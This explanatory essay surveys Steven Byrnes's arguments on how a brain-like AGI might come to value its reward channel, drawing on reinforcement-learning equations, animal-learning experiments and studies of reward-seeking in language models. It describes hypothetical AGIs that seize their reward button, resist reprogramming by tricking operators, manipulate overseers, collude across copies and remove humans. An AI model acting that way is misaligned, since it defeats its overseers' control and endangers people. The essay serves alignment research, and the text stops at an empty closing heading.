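# How to lower the chance that a brain-like AGI comes to value its reward channel

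## What it means for a brain-like AGI to value its reward channel

In reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward function that sends the learner a number for how well things are going, and a learning algorithm changes the learner so that high numbers come more often. The reward channel is everything involved in getting that number to the learner, which may include a person who judges the work, a button for that person to press, a wire, and a place in the computer's memory that holds the result. A capable learner might notice the channel and come to want something about it, such as the press of the button, rather than the good work that earned the press. It would then get more of what it wants by taking over the button than by working.

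Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, has studied this danger in what he calls brain-like AGI. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a machine that can do whatever people can do by thinking, and a brain-like one would use the same learning principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one, and Byrnes calls these systems "hypothetical future" ones in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of his series on the subject. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces the series' 2026 revision, he guesses that superintelligent versions will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could well be more or less. He distinguishes them from today's language models, whose abilities he thinks come overwhelmingly from imitating people. Claims about what a brain-like AGI would want therefore rest on argument, what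 biologists know about brains, and how smaller reinforcement learners work.

### The parts, and one turn of the cycle

In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes divides the brain in two. More than 90% of it by volume, including the cortex, starts out producing garbage and learns everything within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, comes hardwired by the genome, and one of its jobs is to send reward signals to the learning part. Humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning machinery, on this account, but a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's the burying of nuts. (Some neuroscientists and most evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex starts so empty.)

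In an AGI, ordinary source code would replace the hardwired part. Programmers can use any reward function they know how to write, including ones unlike anything in an animal, such as a reward for a rising bank balance. The code has no access to the learner's concepts, so it outputs only a number, which the learner has to interpret.

Three parts of the learning side matter here. The world-model stores the AGI's concepts and predictions, which may in time include predictions about the AGI itself. The planner combines those concepts into plans. The value function scores each plan, and since the AGI acts on the plans that score well, the value function determines what the AGI pursues. None of these parts can query the reward function for the reward an imagined event would bring, so the AGI learns about rewards only by receiving them.

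Suppose such an AGI works on solar cells, and its reward function gives 5 points when a measured cell beats the last one. The planner proposes a thinner coating. The value function rates the idea at 2, which is better than the alternatives, so the idea stays in mind and starts to direct the AGI's actions. If the rating had been poor, the planner would have dropped the idea and generated another. The AGI makes the cell, the cell does well, and the reward is 5 where the value function predicted 2. The difference of 3 is the reward prediction error, which triggers credit assignment. Credit assignment raises the value of whatever concepts were active at that moment, including thin coatings and perhaps the brand of the instrument, even though the brand did not improve the cell.

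Textbooks write the error as

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that just came, V(now) is the value function's estimate before the step of all the reward to come, V(next) is the same estimate after the step, and γ is a number a little below 1 that discounts later rewards. The value function then moves by some fraction of δ. In the example V(now) is 2, r is 5, and V(next) is 0 if nothing more is on the way, so δ is 3. With a fraction of one tenth, thin coatings go from 2 to 2.3. When δ is zero, nothing changes.

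### An agent and the editor of its desires

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* divides a brain-like AGI into two characters. One is an agent with desires, who understands the world and makes plans but at the start wants nothing. The other is a little demon in her head that edits her desires. The demon compares the reward with the agent's own rating of how well things are going. If she rates a situation at 10 and the reward is −5, the demon lowers her desires so that her rating moves closer to the reward. Byrnes uses this division to explain why he thinks many people are wrong to picture such a machine as always planning how to get the most future reward.

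The demon doesn't know what any desire means or why the rewards come when they do, so it follows rules of thumb, such as changing the appeal of whatever the agent is thinking about at the time. Together, the agent and the demon form a system that tends toward more reward. But the agent does all the planning, and she plans for what she wants now. Reward affects her only afterward, through the demon's edits to her desires.

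Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He is quite sure that it would produce very intense feelings, yet he feels close to nothing when he imagines taking it. His world-model contains this knowledge, but no mechanism automatically copies it into his value function, which the drug has never had a chance to change. An AGI could likewise correctly predict that some act would bring enormous reward and still not want to do it.

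This argument matters less for some reinforcement learning algorithms, which are guaranteed to converge on the best possible policy. Once such an algorithm has converged, its ratings match expected reward, so it makes little difference whether one says that it pursues its values or its reward. An AGI in the real world would not finish converging, because there would always be situations it had not yet met. A reader of a later Byrnes essay still thought that an ordinary agent of this type would become a plain reward maximizer. Byrnes disagreed, because he expects a full AGI to model its own values and prefer to keep them.

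An AGI with no interest in reward can still have a reason to interfere with its reward channel, because the channel could change what it wants. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream drifted from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if something in his brain gradually stopped him loving his children. An agent who knows about the demon may feel the same way about losing her own deepest desires and try to sabotage the demon.

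### What exactly it might want

An AGI's desires attach to concepts in its world-model, so it can't want something it has no concept of. Once it has learned how its own training works, it has concepts for every part of the reward channel. It might want the button to be pressed, the person behind the button to approve, or the internal signal, a number in memory, to be high. Or it might want a feeling that goes along with the signal, if it has feelings.

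An AGI that "wants reward" may want the person's approval, the button press, or the signal the press sends to the computer. These normally occur together, but cutting the wire between the button and the computer shows which one the AGI wants. An AGI that wants the press is satisfied, at first, by a press that does nothing. One that wants approval is satisfied by a smile and does not value a press it got by threats. One that wants the signal will repair the wire or, better for its purposes, bypass the person by writing the number into memory itself.

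The feeling is the hardest of the four to define. In his *Valence series*, on how brains mark thoughts as good or bad, Byrnes suggests that pleasure is a separate brain signal from the one that makes a thought attractive. Psychologists similarly distinguish liking from wanting. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would have a fairly clear claim to consciousness, but even if it were conscious, its reward signal might not be its pleasure.

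Only a desire for the signal or for the feeling is wireheading in the strict sense. The word comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to send current through a wire in their brains. In work the psychologist James Olds published in 1958, rats pressed the lever for up to 24 hours without stopping to eat, drink or rest, until they collapsed. By analogy, an AGI wireheads when it edits its own memory to set the reward to the maximum.

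Byrnes distinguishes between a weak and a strong wireheading drive. An agent with the weak drive wants more reward, other things equal, while an agent with the strong drive cares only about reward. If the wish to feel good is a rough human equivalent, nearly everyone has the weak drive and hardly anyone has the strong one, since people also want other things, such as for their friends to be well.

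He expects AGIs to turn out much the same. An AGI will avoid the strong drive if credit assignment has made even one other thing attractive to it, even once. The weak drive is much harder to avoid, because sooner or later an unexpected reward will arrive while the AGI is thinking about its reward signal, and the signal will get some of the credit. How much it gets depends on the timing and order of events, and on which concepts the system favors. An AGI that has the weak drive and access to its own code could also give itself the strong one.

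### The reward button in plain view

The simplest reward function for a general-purpose AGI is a button on the wall that a person presses when the AGI has done well. Byrnes analyzes this plan in *Reward button alignment* (2025). He calls it terrible, and studies it partly because he expects it to tempt people.

He thinks the AGI would want the person to press the button if the programmers follow these steps. They first let the AGI learn about the world, perhaps from videos in a closed environment. Then they switch off or shrink its other rewards, such as one for satisfying curiosity, and they may also reset the value function to zero so that no older desire competes. They give the AGI a video feed of the button and press it a few times. After that, they keep their word about when they will press it.

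The video feed matters because it shows the AGI a conspicuous event, the button press, right before each reward. The AGI is thinking about the press when the prediction error arrives, so credit assignment attaches value to the press. Hiding the button removes this event and changes the outcome, though Byrnes doesn't think it makes the plan a good one. The AGI also has to experience the presses. Telling it about the button would update its world-model without making its value function favor the press, just as Byrnes knows about cocaine but doesn't crave it. He compares the first presses to the first few hits of an addictive drug.

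Byrnes argues that one or two rewards can be enough to make an agent want something, because it can then use its world-model to work out how to get it. For example, one delicious meal at a restaurant is enough to make a person want to go back. The person can then book a table and work out which bus to take around the road construction, without having practiced any of it. By contrast, AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, needed millions of rewards to play well.

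An AGI that wants its reward button pressed would do useful work. Byrnes imagines giving it an account with $100,000 and promising to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. He would press it only after a further year in which lawyers and accountants look for anything crooked. An AGI that believed him would make the money, but purely as a means of getting the button pressed.

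In his earlier essay on desires and wireheading, Byrnes was less sure, writing that a robot with a remote-control reward button might or might not want to grab the remote. The two positions are compatible. Byrnes agrees with the researcher Alex Turner that reinforcement learners don't inevitably come to want their reward button pressed, but he claims that programmers can make this happen by following the recipe. A team that gave no thought to the problem could easily end up following it, with a visible button and an operator who reliably presses it.

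Readers of the 2025 essay raised some good objections. One is that human addicts often wish they could stop wanting the drug, so a clever AGI might also treat its craving as foreign and remove it. Byrnes replies that addicts feel this way because they have many other drives, which the programmers have removed from this AGI. Another objection is that the desire might generalize oddly, for example to all red buttons. Byrnes replies that the AGI would press other red buttons, get no reward, and learn not to want them, because it keeps learning as it acts. This second reply does not cover a button that the AGI builds and connects to its own reward channel, since pressing it would produce reward. Byrnes accepts this and relies on computer security to stop the AGI from making that connection.

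All of this reasoning relies on an analogy with drugs. It is well known that a few strong rewards can produce a lasting desire in animals and people. But it is much less certain what a mind would do with such a desire if it could inspect and rewrite itself, because no addict has been able to do that with any precision.

### Why it is dangerous

Byrnes thinks an AGI that wants to wirehead could be dangerous while it is still planning to do so. Comparing it to a person in the middle of a drug high, useless but no threat to anyone, leaves out this earlier stage. When the AGI first thinks of setting its reward to the maximum, it rates the plan highly. But it can predict that the operators would notice, switch it off, and fix the fault. The plan now looks much worse, so the AGI looks for one in which the operators can't interfere. It might first take control of the building or the power grid,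 or build a second AI to stand guard while it wireheads.

The same reasoning applies to an AGI that wants something other than reward. *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in Byrnes's series, describes an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open a laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it, predicts that this would make a cure less likely, and rejects the idea. It considers tricking her, predicts that this would let it carry on with its work, and keeps the idea. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals about the future find the same things useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Valuing the reward channel differs from valuing a cancer cure because people control the channel. An AGI that wants its reward button pressed depends on their goodwill for as long as they control the button, and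 they can always change their minds.

A weak wireheading drive motivates the same behavior less strongly. Other desires can outweigh it, and Byrnes hopes that a cautious AGI, one that avoids drastic acts when its desires conflict, would leave the channel alone. That protection weakens as the AGI becomes more capable and would have to sacrifice less to take over.

Byrnes doesn't claim to know what a button-loving AGI would do once it had power. It might force people to press the button, drug them until they wanted to, build a robot to press it, or install more buttons. He expects it would probably want to get rid of most or all humans if it could, since any of them might interfere. The details depend on how the value function rates situations far outside its experience, which is hard to predict for any learned function.

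One proposal is to use such an AGI only briefly. The operators would ask it for a better way to align AGIs, promise to press the reward button if they liked the answer, and rely on their security to hold until then. Byrnes doubts this would work and sees two ways it could fail. The AGI may write a plan that convinces people but doesn't work, or it may find that manipulating its operators is easier than solving the problem. Having two copies debate each other would help with bad plans, but both would gain from seizing the buttons, so they would have a reason to cooperate.

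Better security might still delay a rebellion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more elaborate version of the button in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Byrnes quotes. Instead of button presses, the AI receives secret strings of numbers, which its operators can destroy at the first sign of an attack. The first string is worth 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next string, that cooperation carries less than 1%, and that an AI that loses one string gets no more. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.98 of the total, even if a successful rebel gets everything. Cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, from the first string alone, so the AI cooperates.

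Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to install a schedule of satisfaction like this in a learned value function. Programmers could train an AGI to want the strings, but he considers that only slightly better than training it to want the button on the wall. Bostrom also noted that the AI may not trust its keepers to deliver the promised reward. If it thinks there is a 3% chance that they will break their promise and a 2% chance that a rebellion will fail, cooperation is worth at most 0.97 and rebellion at least 0.9702 (0.98 × 0.99), so it rebels.

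## What decides which concept gets credit for a reward

When a brain-like AGI gets an unexpected reward, many concepts may be active at once, such as the solar cell, the thin coating, the operator's hand, the button, and the number in memory. Credit assignment raises the value of some of these more than others, and how the credit is divided determines whether the AGI comes to value solar cells or buttons. Most of the design choices meant to keep an AGI from valuing its reward channel work by changing this division. The evidence on how credit is divided comes from Byrnes's rules of thumb, an equation psychologists developed for animals, and some recent work on language models.

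### Byrnes's rules of thumb

Byrnes's basic rule is that credit goes to whatever thought is active when the prediction error arrives. This rule is crude and can credit the wrong thought. He retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date, took them for love, and discovered later that evening that she was coming down with flu.

Which concept gets credit depends a good deal on exact timing. Suppose a man is thinking about a television programme when somebody punches him in the back. His thoughts jump to the punch, and at almost the same time his brain updates its predictions of pain. If the update came before the jump, he would brace for a punch whenever he thought of the programme. Byrnes believes that the brain mostly updates after the jump.

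*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers the possibility that credit for a reward goes mainly to signals that come slightly before the prediction error. The reward signal would then be a poor candidate, since it arrives with the error. This would give some protection against wireheading in the strict sense, but none against wanting the button press, which happens a fraction of a second earlier, when signals would get the most credit.

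The order of learning also matters over months and years. A child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Much later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward. By then the candy concept already predicts it well, so there is no prediction error left to make the brain signals attractive to her. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers", because the first good predictor keeps the credit. He compares it to "explaining away" in statistics, where one good explanation of the evidence leaves less need for another.

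Built-in priors, or biases toward crediting some kinds of concept, also matter. Byrnes suspects that when a simple function of sensory input and an abstract idea both predict the reward, the brain favors the simple function. He bases this on anatomy, because the amygdala seems to learn from fairly simple sensory patterns, while parts of the prefrontal cortex can use abstract knowledge. He also says he is confused about how this works. In an AGI, the bias could help or hurt. The AGI would know about a number in memory only by inference, so the bias would make that number less likely to get credit. But a button on a video feed is a simple sight and "honest work" is an abstraction, so the bias would favor the button.

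His remaining rule, which explains the cocaine example, is that credit depends on first-hand experience and hardly at all on hearsay. An AGI that reads its own training code therefore gains a concept of its reward signal but does not yet desire it.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Byrnes attaches no numbers to these rules. Psychologists have had an equation for part of the same process since 1972, when Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals learn which cues predict an outcome such as food or a shock. After each trial, the value of every cue that was present changes by

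ΔV_i = α_i × β × (λ − ΣV)

Here V_i is the value of cue i, or how strongly the cue makes the animal expect the outcome. α_i, between 0 and 1, is how noticeable the cue is. β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, since animals learn faster from a strong shock than from a weak one. λ is the most value that the outcome can support, and it is zero when no outcome comes. ΣV is the total value of all the cues present on that trial. The part in brackets is a reward prediction error, like the δ of the previous section except that it doesn't account for time. All the cues present share this error, so a cue can gain value only from the part of the outcome that the others don't already predict.

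Let λ and β both be 1, and treat concepts in the AGI's mind as cues. Its task concept has an α of 0.1 and its button concept an α of 0.3, and both start with a value of 0. On the first rewarded trial the error is 1, so the task concept gains 0.1 and the button concept 0.3. Their values now total 0.4, which leaves an error of 0.6 on the next trial and gains of 0.06 and 0.18. The button concept always gains three times as much, so when the total reaches 1 it has 75% of the value and the task concept has 25%. Swapping the two α values reverses these shares. A designer who can make the work more vivid than the button can therefore shift most of the value to the task concept without changing the rewards.

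Now suppose the AGI doesn't know about the button for the first ten trials, so only the task concept gains credit, at an effective rate (α times β) of 0.3. Each trial closes 30% of the remaining gap, so after ten trials the gap is 0.7^10, or about 0.03, and the task concept has reached about 0.97. When the AGI later learns about the button, the two concepts can share only the remaining 0.03, an effect psychologists call blocking. If they are equally noticeable, the button concept ends at about 0.014.

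The result depends on thorough early training. At an effective learning rate of 0.1, the task concept reaches only 0.65 after ten trials. A button concept that learns at 0.3 then gets three quarters of the remaining credit and ends at 0.26. The result also depends on the reward staying the same size. If the reward doubles when the button comes into view, the prediction error jumps to about 1.03, and an equally noticeable button gets half of that.

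The operator's mistakes in judging the work also undo blocking. Suppose the task concept holds all the value. If the operator presses the button for bad work, the AGI gets a reward it didn't expect, and the button gains value because it was present and good work wasn't. If the operator overlooks good work, the AGI expects a reward that doesn't come, and the task concept loses value. These mistakes move value from the task concept to the button until the button has all of it, because the button predicts reward better.

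Animals show something similar. In 1968 Wagner and colleagues presented a light together with one of two tones, and the outcome followed on half of the trials. The tones predicted the outcome for one group of animals but not for the other. Although the light was equally informative for both groups, the animals with the informative tones responded much less to the light.

### Blocking and overshadowing in rats

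Leon Kamin demonstrated blocking before the equation existed. In the late 1960s he taught rats to press a lever for food, then played a three-minute cue that ended in a shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of presses during the cue by the total during the cue and the three minutes before it. This ratio is 0.5 for a rat that isn't afraid and 0 for one that stops pressing.

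Kamin gave one group of rats 16 trials in which a noise preceded a shock, then 8 in which the noise and a light preceded it together. When he tested the light alone, these rats scored 0.45, which means they hardly feared it. A control group that had only the 8 trials with both cues scored 0.05, which means strong fear. Both groups had seen the light before a shock eight times. Rats that had 24 trials with the noise and first saw the light in the test scored 0.44, almost the same as the first group. But when Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes at the light's first appearance, rats already trained on the noise did learn to fear the light, as they should if surprise drives learning.

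In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested the role of surprise more directly in a blocking experiment on rats, with sugar water as the reward. As the expected sugar water arrived with the new cue present, the researchers used laser light to activate dopamine neurons, which many neuroscientists think carry the reward prediction error. The rats then learned about the new cue, apparently because the stimulation supplied the error signal that the expected reward did not produce.

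The 25% and 75% split is an example of overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about a cue when a more noticeable one comes with it. In experiments that Nicholas Mackintosh published in 1976, a loud noise interfered with rats' learning about a light more than a soft noise did. The effect doesn't always appear, and it can reverse. The equation predicts that a distinctive taste would take credit away from a weak odor, but Kenneth Rusiniak and colleagues reported in 1979 that rats avoided the odor more strongly after an illness if the taste had come with it.

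Blocking has been harder to replicate. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016), Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments on rodents, with procedures very close or identical to those of earlier studies. None produced blocking. Maes and colleagues suggested that journals may have published the successful experiments and not the failed ones.

Fabian Soto replied in 2018 that current theories predict such failures when both cues belong to the same sense, such as two sounds, and that ten of the 15 experiments used such cues. His explanation doesn't cover the other five failures. Maes and colleagues disputed his theory and his statistics, and asked for experiments on when blocking occurs and when it doesn't. Blocking does happen in animals, but nobody can confidently predict how large it will be in a new setup.

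The doubts about rats only partly apply to a machine. If programmers write a value function that adds up separate inputs and corrects them all with one shared error, blocking follows from the arithmetic. But an AGI's concepts wouldn't be separate inputs. "I did this well" and "the operator is about to be pleased" could share much of the same activity inside a neural network. Training one would then also train the other, and the two concepts would be more like Soto's two sounds than like a noise and a light.

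### Delays, and what goes with what

Experiments on delayed reward support Byrnes's emphasis on timing. In 1948 Robert Grice trained rats to choose between a black and a white alley, and took care that nothing in the apparatus could remind them of their choice while they waited for food. Even half a second of delay slowed their learning. Rats that waited 5 seconds needed hundreds of trials, and some that waited 10 seconds never learned. Rats can learn with longer delays in other tasks. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues found in 1992 that rats could learn to press a lever for food that came 32 seconds later, but not 64 seconds later.

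An AGI may do weeks of work before anyone rewards it. The button press comes right before the reward, but the work gets direct credit only if the AGI is thinking about it when the reward arrives. An operator could help by reviewing the work with the AGI just beforehand, though this would also make the AGI think about the operator's approval.

The best-known evidence for built-in priors is a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. Thirsty rats drank flavored water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash of light and a click. Garcia and Koelling made some of the rats sick, with X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks. Afterward they offered the rats flavored water without the light and click, and plain water with them. The rats that had been sick avoided the flavored water but drank the plain water, while the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

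The two kinds of learning also differ in timing. A rat can learn to avoid a taste even when the sickness comes an hour or more later, far longer than the delays that kept Grice's rats from learning. Byrnes offers a possible mechanism for both facts. The circuit that predicts nausea may receive input from the part of the cortex that handles taste, and little from the parts that handle sight or hearing. He cites work suggesting that neurons in the taste area stay in a special state for hours after they fire, so they can still get credit when the sickness comes.

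This is encouraging for a designer, because it suggests that wiring can make one association easy and another very hard. But evolution had an advantage. Taste reaches the brain through its own nerves, so the genome can specify where taste signals go. An AGI learns its concepts from scratch, and no wire carries only "the operator's approval", so a programmer would have to find that concept before they could keep it from getting credit.

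### Concepts that predict reward in every task

Suppose the AGI now does ten kinds of work instead of one, each with its own concept, and the operator presses the same button after all of them. Suppose also that the concepts are equally noticeable and their values change slowly. The button concept takes part in ten times as many updates as any one task concept, so it gains about ten times as much value. Learning stops when the values of the button concept and the current task's concept add up to 1, which leaves the button at about 0.91 and each task concept at 0.09. With a single task, the button and task concepts would each have ended at 0.5.

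By this argument, anything the tasks have in common gets more credit, not only the reward channel. "Doing what the operator asked" also applies to all ten kinds of work, and if it were as noticeable as the button, it would get as large a share of the credit. The danger is greatest when each task has its own standard of success and only the reward channel stays the same.

Researchers have begun to study a related process in language models, namely which habits become more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team verified the framework across several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that more varied training,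 with the amount of computing held fixed, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, illustrates how this could happen. On each attempt at a task, the learner either reasons about how someone will grade it or just does the task. Each approach has a success rate that improves with practice, and the more successful approach becomes more common. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader can take over if it works better from the start or improves faster. With more environments, practice in one also helps in the others, so given enough variety, even a learner that at first hardly ever thinks about the grader can end up doing so routinely.

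That result holds only if reasoning about the grader helps on average and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skill does. The model also assumes that a learner thinking about the grader gains nothing from getting better at the task itself, an assumption the post calls probably pretty unrealistic. A reader added that generality alone can't single out reward-seeking, since arithmetic is useful in many environments too.

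A habit can also spread without doing anything to earn reward. In one experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small simulated learner received rewards that depended only on the hidden quality of its actions. The actions also had a second trait, which was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. This trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if none of the actions had it at the start. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate a trait's spread to its covariance with reproductive success, closely matched the changes. A concept in an AGI could likewise gain value just by accompanying good work, but not if the AGI never thinks of it.

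Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. The outcome resembles Finders Keepers, but the cause is probably different. The more often the model uses a strategy, the more chances that strategy has to earn reward, whereas blocking occurs because the prediction error disappears once an earlier concept predicts the reward.

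Tests on real language models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find this effect when it applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after its training on automatically checkable tasks. With only one model that showed the effect and one that didn't, it is hard to tell which difference in training matters. Neither result is much evidence about an AGI that learns its values while it plans and acts.

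### Where a planning agent departs from the rule

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes a learner that responds to cues. An AGI also makes plans, so it can pursue something with almost no value of its own as a means to something it values. Even with blocking, an AGI that cares only about solar cells, with a button concept worth 0.014, may still want to control the button if it expects the presses to change what it cares about.

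Credit assignment can also make something valued as a means become valued for itself. When Byrnes got his first smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was reaching for it without knowing why, because credit assignment had made the reaching itself attractive. The V(next) term in the equation for δ causes this by raising the value of a step that leads somewhere valuable, even before any reward arrives. An AGI that often secures its reward button for some other purpose could come to like securing it.

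An agent with a world-model can also revise its values by thinking. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* points out that the agent can imagine a sequence of events, notice that its value function and its predictions of reward disagree, and change one to fit the other. Byrnes maintains that only actual rewards can systematically pull the agent's desires toward particular things in the world. It is an open question how much value might still spread from one concept to another through these revisions, and the rule about hearsay depends on the answer.

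An animal can start to want something before it has ever found it rewarding. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment in which rats learned that a lever came with a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. The rats immediately and eagerly approached the lever, before they had tasted salt while craving it.

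Byrnes explains this with two layers. The brain learns many separate predictions, such as "this leads to salt", and a hardwired circuit combines them with the body's current needs to determine whether a thought is good. He likes this design for AGI because programmers could immediately change the AGI's desires by changing how much each prediction counts. The drawback is that a concept could become attractive just because one of those predictions applies to it, even if it never got credit for a reward.

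A clever agent may also interfere with credit assignment by choosing what it thinks about. Byrnes can't cry at will, but he can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. He thinks a person with enough skill could learn to like something they hate by thinking the right thoughts at the right time. An AGI that wanted to keep caring about solar cells could deliberately think about them whenever it got a reward. An AGI with a weak wireheading drive could strengthen that drive by thinking about its reward signal instead.

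Finally, even a small share of the value may become important once a planner uses it. Suppose the AGI values a good solar cell at 0.99 and a button press at 0.014, and its value function adds up the value of everything in a plan. A plan to make one cell scores 0.99. A plan to seize the button and press it a hundred times scores 1.4, so the AGI prefers it. If each extra press added less value, the AGI could still prefer the solar cell. The training described here would not show which kind of value function the AGI had learned, because it never offered the AGI a hundred presses at once.

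## Keeping the source of reward out of the learner's view

If an AGI sees a button press just before a reward, it tends to attribute the reward to the press. The obvious countermeasure is to keep the AGI from seeing where the reward comes from. Designers might do this outside the AGI, by hiding the people who score its work, or inside it, by cutting a connection between the reward signal and the world-model.

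### Two ways to hide it

Byrnes describes the first way in *Reward button alignment*, quoting one of his earlier posts. When the AGI writes an email and presses "send", the operators pause it with some probability. A person reads the email and scores it. The operators then restart the AGI, and the score goes straight into its reward signal. For the AGI, the reward comes with the act of sending, which Byrnes compares to swallowing food when hungry. The AGI never sees a person reach for a button or look disappointed before giving a bad score.

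The credit then goes to whatever the AGI had in mind as it pressed "send", such as the act of sending, the person it was writing to, or the problem it had solved. The designer hopes that "a good email" gets most of the credit, but "an email the reader will like" could just as easily get it, which causes trouble later.

The second way is to leave the reward signal out of the world-model's inputs. People can tell when something feels rewarding, so the human brain presumably passes some version of the signal to the parts that model the world. A programmer could omit that connection. The reward would still reach the value function and change what the AGI wants, but the world-model would have no direct information about it. The AGI couldn't want a high signal until it learned about the signal in some other way.

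These measures protect against different desires. Pausing keeps the AGI from seeing the button press and the person's face, but the AGI may still notice a burst of satisfaction and come to want that. Omitting the connection hides the burst, but if a person presses a button in plain view, the learning algorithm still credits the press, and the AGI comes to want presses.

### What rats do with a visible cue

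Experiments on rats give some idea of how much a visible cue matters. Flagel, Clark and colleagues reported one in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011). A lever appeared in the cage for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a tray elsewhere, whether or not the rat had touched the lever. The rats came from two lines that researchers had bred for 20 generations, one to react strongly to new surroundings and the other to react weakly.

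With training, the ten rats from the first line ran to the lever and kept touching it. The ten from the second line went to the food tray as soon as the lever appeared. Researchers call the first behavior sign-tracking and the second goal-tracking. Both groups learned at the same rate, so the lever was an equally good signal for both.

Flagel and colleagues then tested whether rats wanted the lever for itself. They stopped giving food and let the rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly. Rats from both lines poked more than control rats that had seen the lever and received food at unrelated times, and the difference was larger in the sign-tracking line. The rats would thus work for a visible cue that had never been a means of getting food.

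Ordinary rats vary in the same way. In *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) pooled results from 1,878 rats and classed 35% as sign-trackers, 30% as goal-trackers and 35% as intermediate, though they call the cutoffs somewhat arbitrary. In two datasets, a rat's preference for the lever over the food tray correlated at 0.62 and 0.64 with how hard it later worked to see the lever.

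Cues made of sound reportedly produce only goal-tracking. A rat can approach and grab a lever, but not a tone. If AGIs were similar, a designer who couldn't hide a cue completely could at least avoid one with a definite place and shape. That is a guess, since an AGI may have no body to approach things with.

A desire for the cue might also outlast the reward. According to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019), several studies found that sign-trackers were slower to give up on a cue after the food stopped coming or lost its appeal, though another study contested this.

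The same experiments complicate the idea that all learning about reward comes from one prediction error. Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in five rats from each line over six days. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as expected if dopamine carries the reward prediction error. The goal-trackers showed no such shift, although they had learned that the lever predicted food. The researchers also gave rats a dopamine-blocking drug during seven training sessions and tested them without it in the eighth. Rats from the sign-tracking line had not learned to approach the lever, but those from the goal-tracking line went to the food tray as if they had trained normally.

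Learning what a cue predicts thus seems partly separate from learning to want the cue, much as the world-model is separate from the value function in Byrnes's account. But a later study, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking*, found that rats need one type of dopamine receptor, D1, to learn either behavior.

The rats in these experiments had the same training but came to want different things, which is worrying for an AGI project. Breeding makes a difference, and Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that hardship before weaning produces more sign-trackers. A team whose first AGI ignored a visible button couldn't assume that the next one would ignore it too, especially after changing the design. It is less clear whether people vary in the same way. *When cues take the wheel* (2026) describes similar differences in humans, but researchers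 mostly have to infer them from where people look, because people rarely walk up to a cue.

### What the designer gives up

When an AGI knows about the reward button, its operator can motivate it by promising to press the button. Byrnes's offer to press it in return for $1 billion works because the AGI wants the press and believes him. An AGI trained with a hidden reward source has never learned to want a press, so the same offer would not motivate it. It will follow instructions only if earlier rewards have made it want to follow them for their own sake.

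Byrnes would prefer an AGI that simply likes doing what people ask. An AGI that works for button presses sees its work only as a means to an end, as someone fetching a sweater from upstairs sees the climb, and would skip the work if it could. An AGI that likes doing what people ask would not have this reason to cheat. But Byrnes thinks this kind of motivation is harder to achieve than some of his readers suppose.

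Training is also slower when operators can't promise rewards. A dog trainer can't tell a dog that it will get a treat for walking on its hind legs, so the trainer has to reward small steps in that direction. Byrnes points out that an AGI understands language, so operators with a reward button could tell it what would earn a reward. Operators who hide the source of reward lose part of that advantage, at least early on, because they have to wait for the AGI to do something good, or nearly good, before they can reward it.

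The AGI also has to stay paused until the operators finish judging its work. A person can read an email in a minute, but Byrnes wanted a year to check that the billion dollars had been made honestly. An AGI paused for a year does no work, and the world will have changed by the time it restarts. The operators would therefore be tempted to score what they can check quickly, such as whether a business plan sounds sensible.

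Hiding the source of reward also gives the designer less control over what the rewards reinforce. If the AGI sees a conspicuous button press right before every reward, it is fairly easy to guess what the AGI will want. Without the press, the credit is spread over everything that was in the AGI's mind at the time. It might come to like sending emails, for example, and send too many. The operators could correct that particular mistake by giving useless emails low scores, but they would first have to notice it.

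### How the AGI could find out

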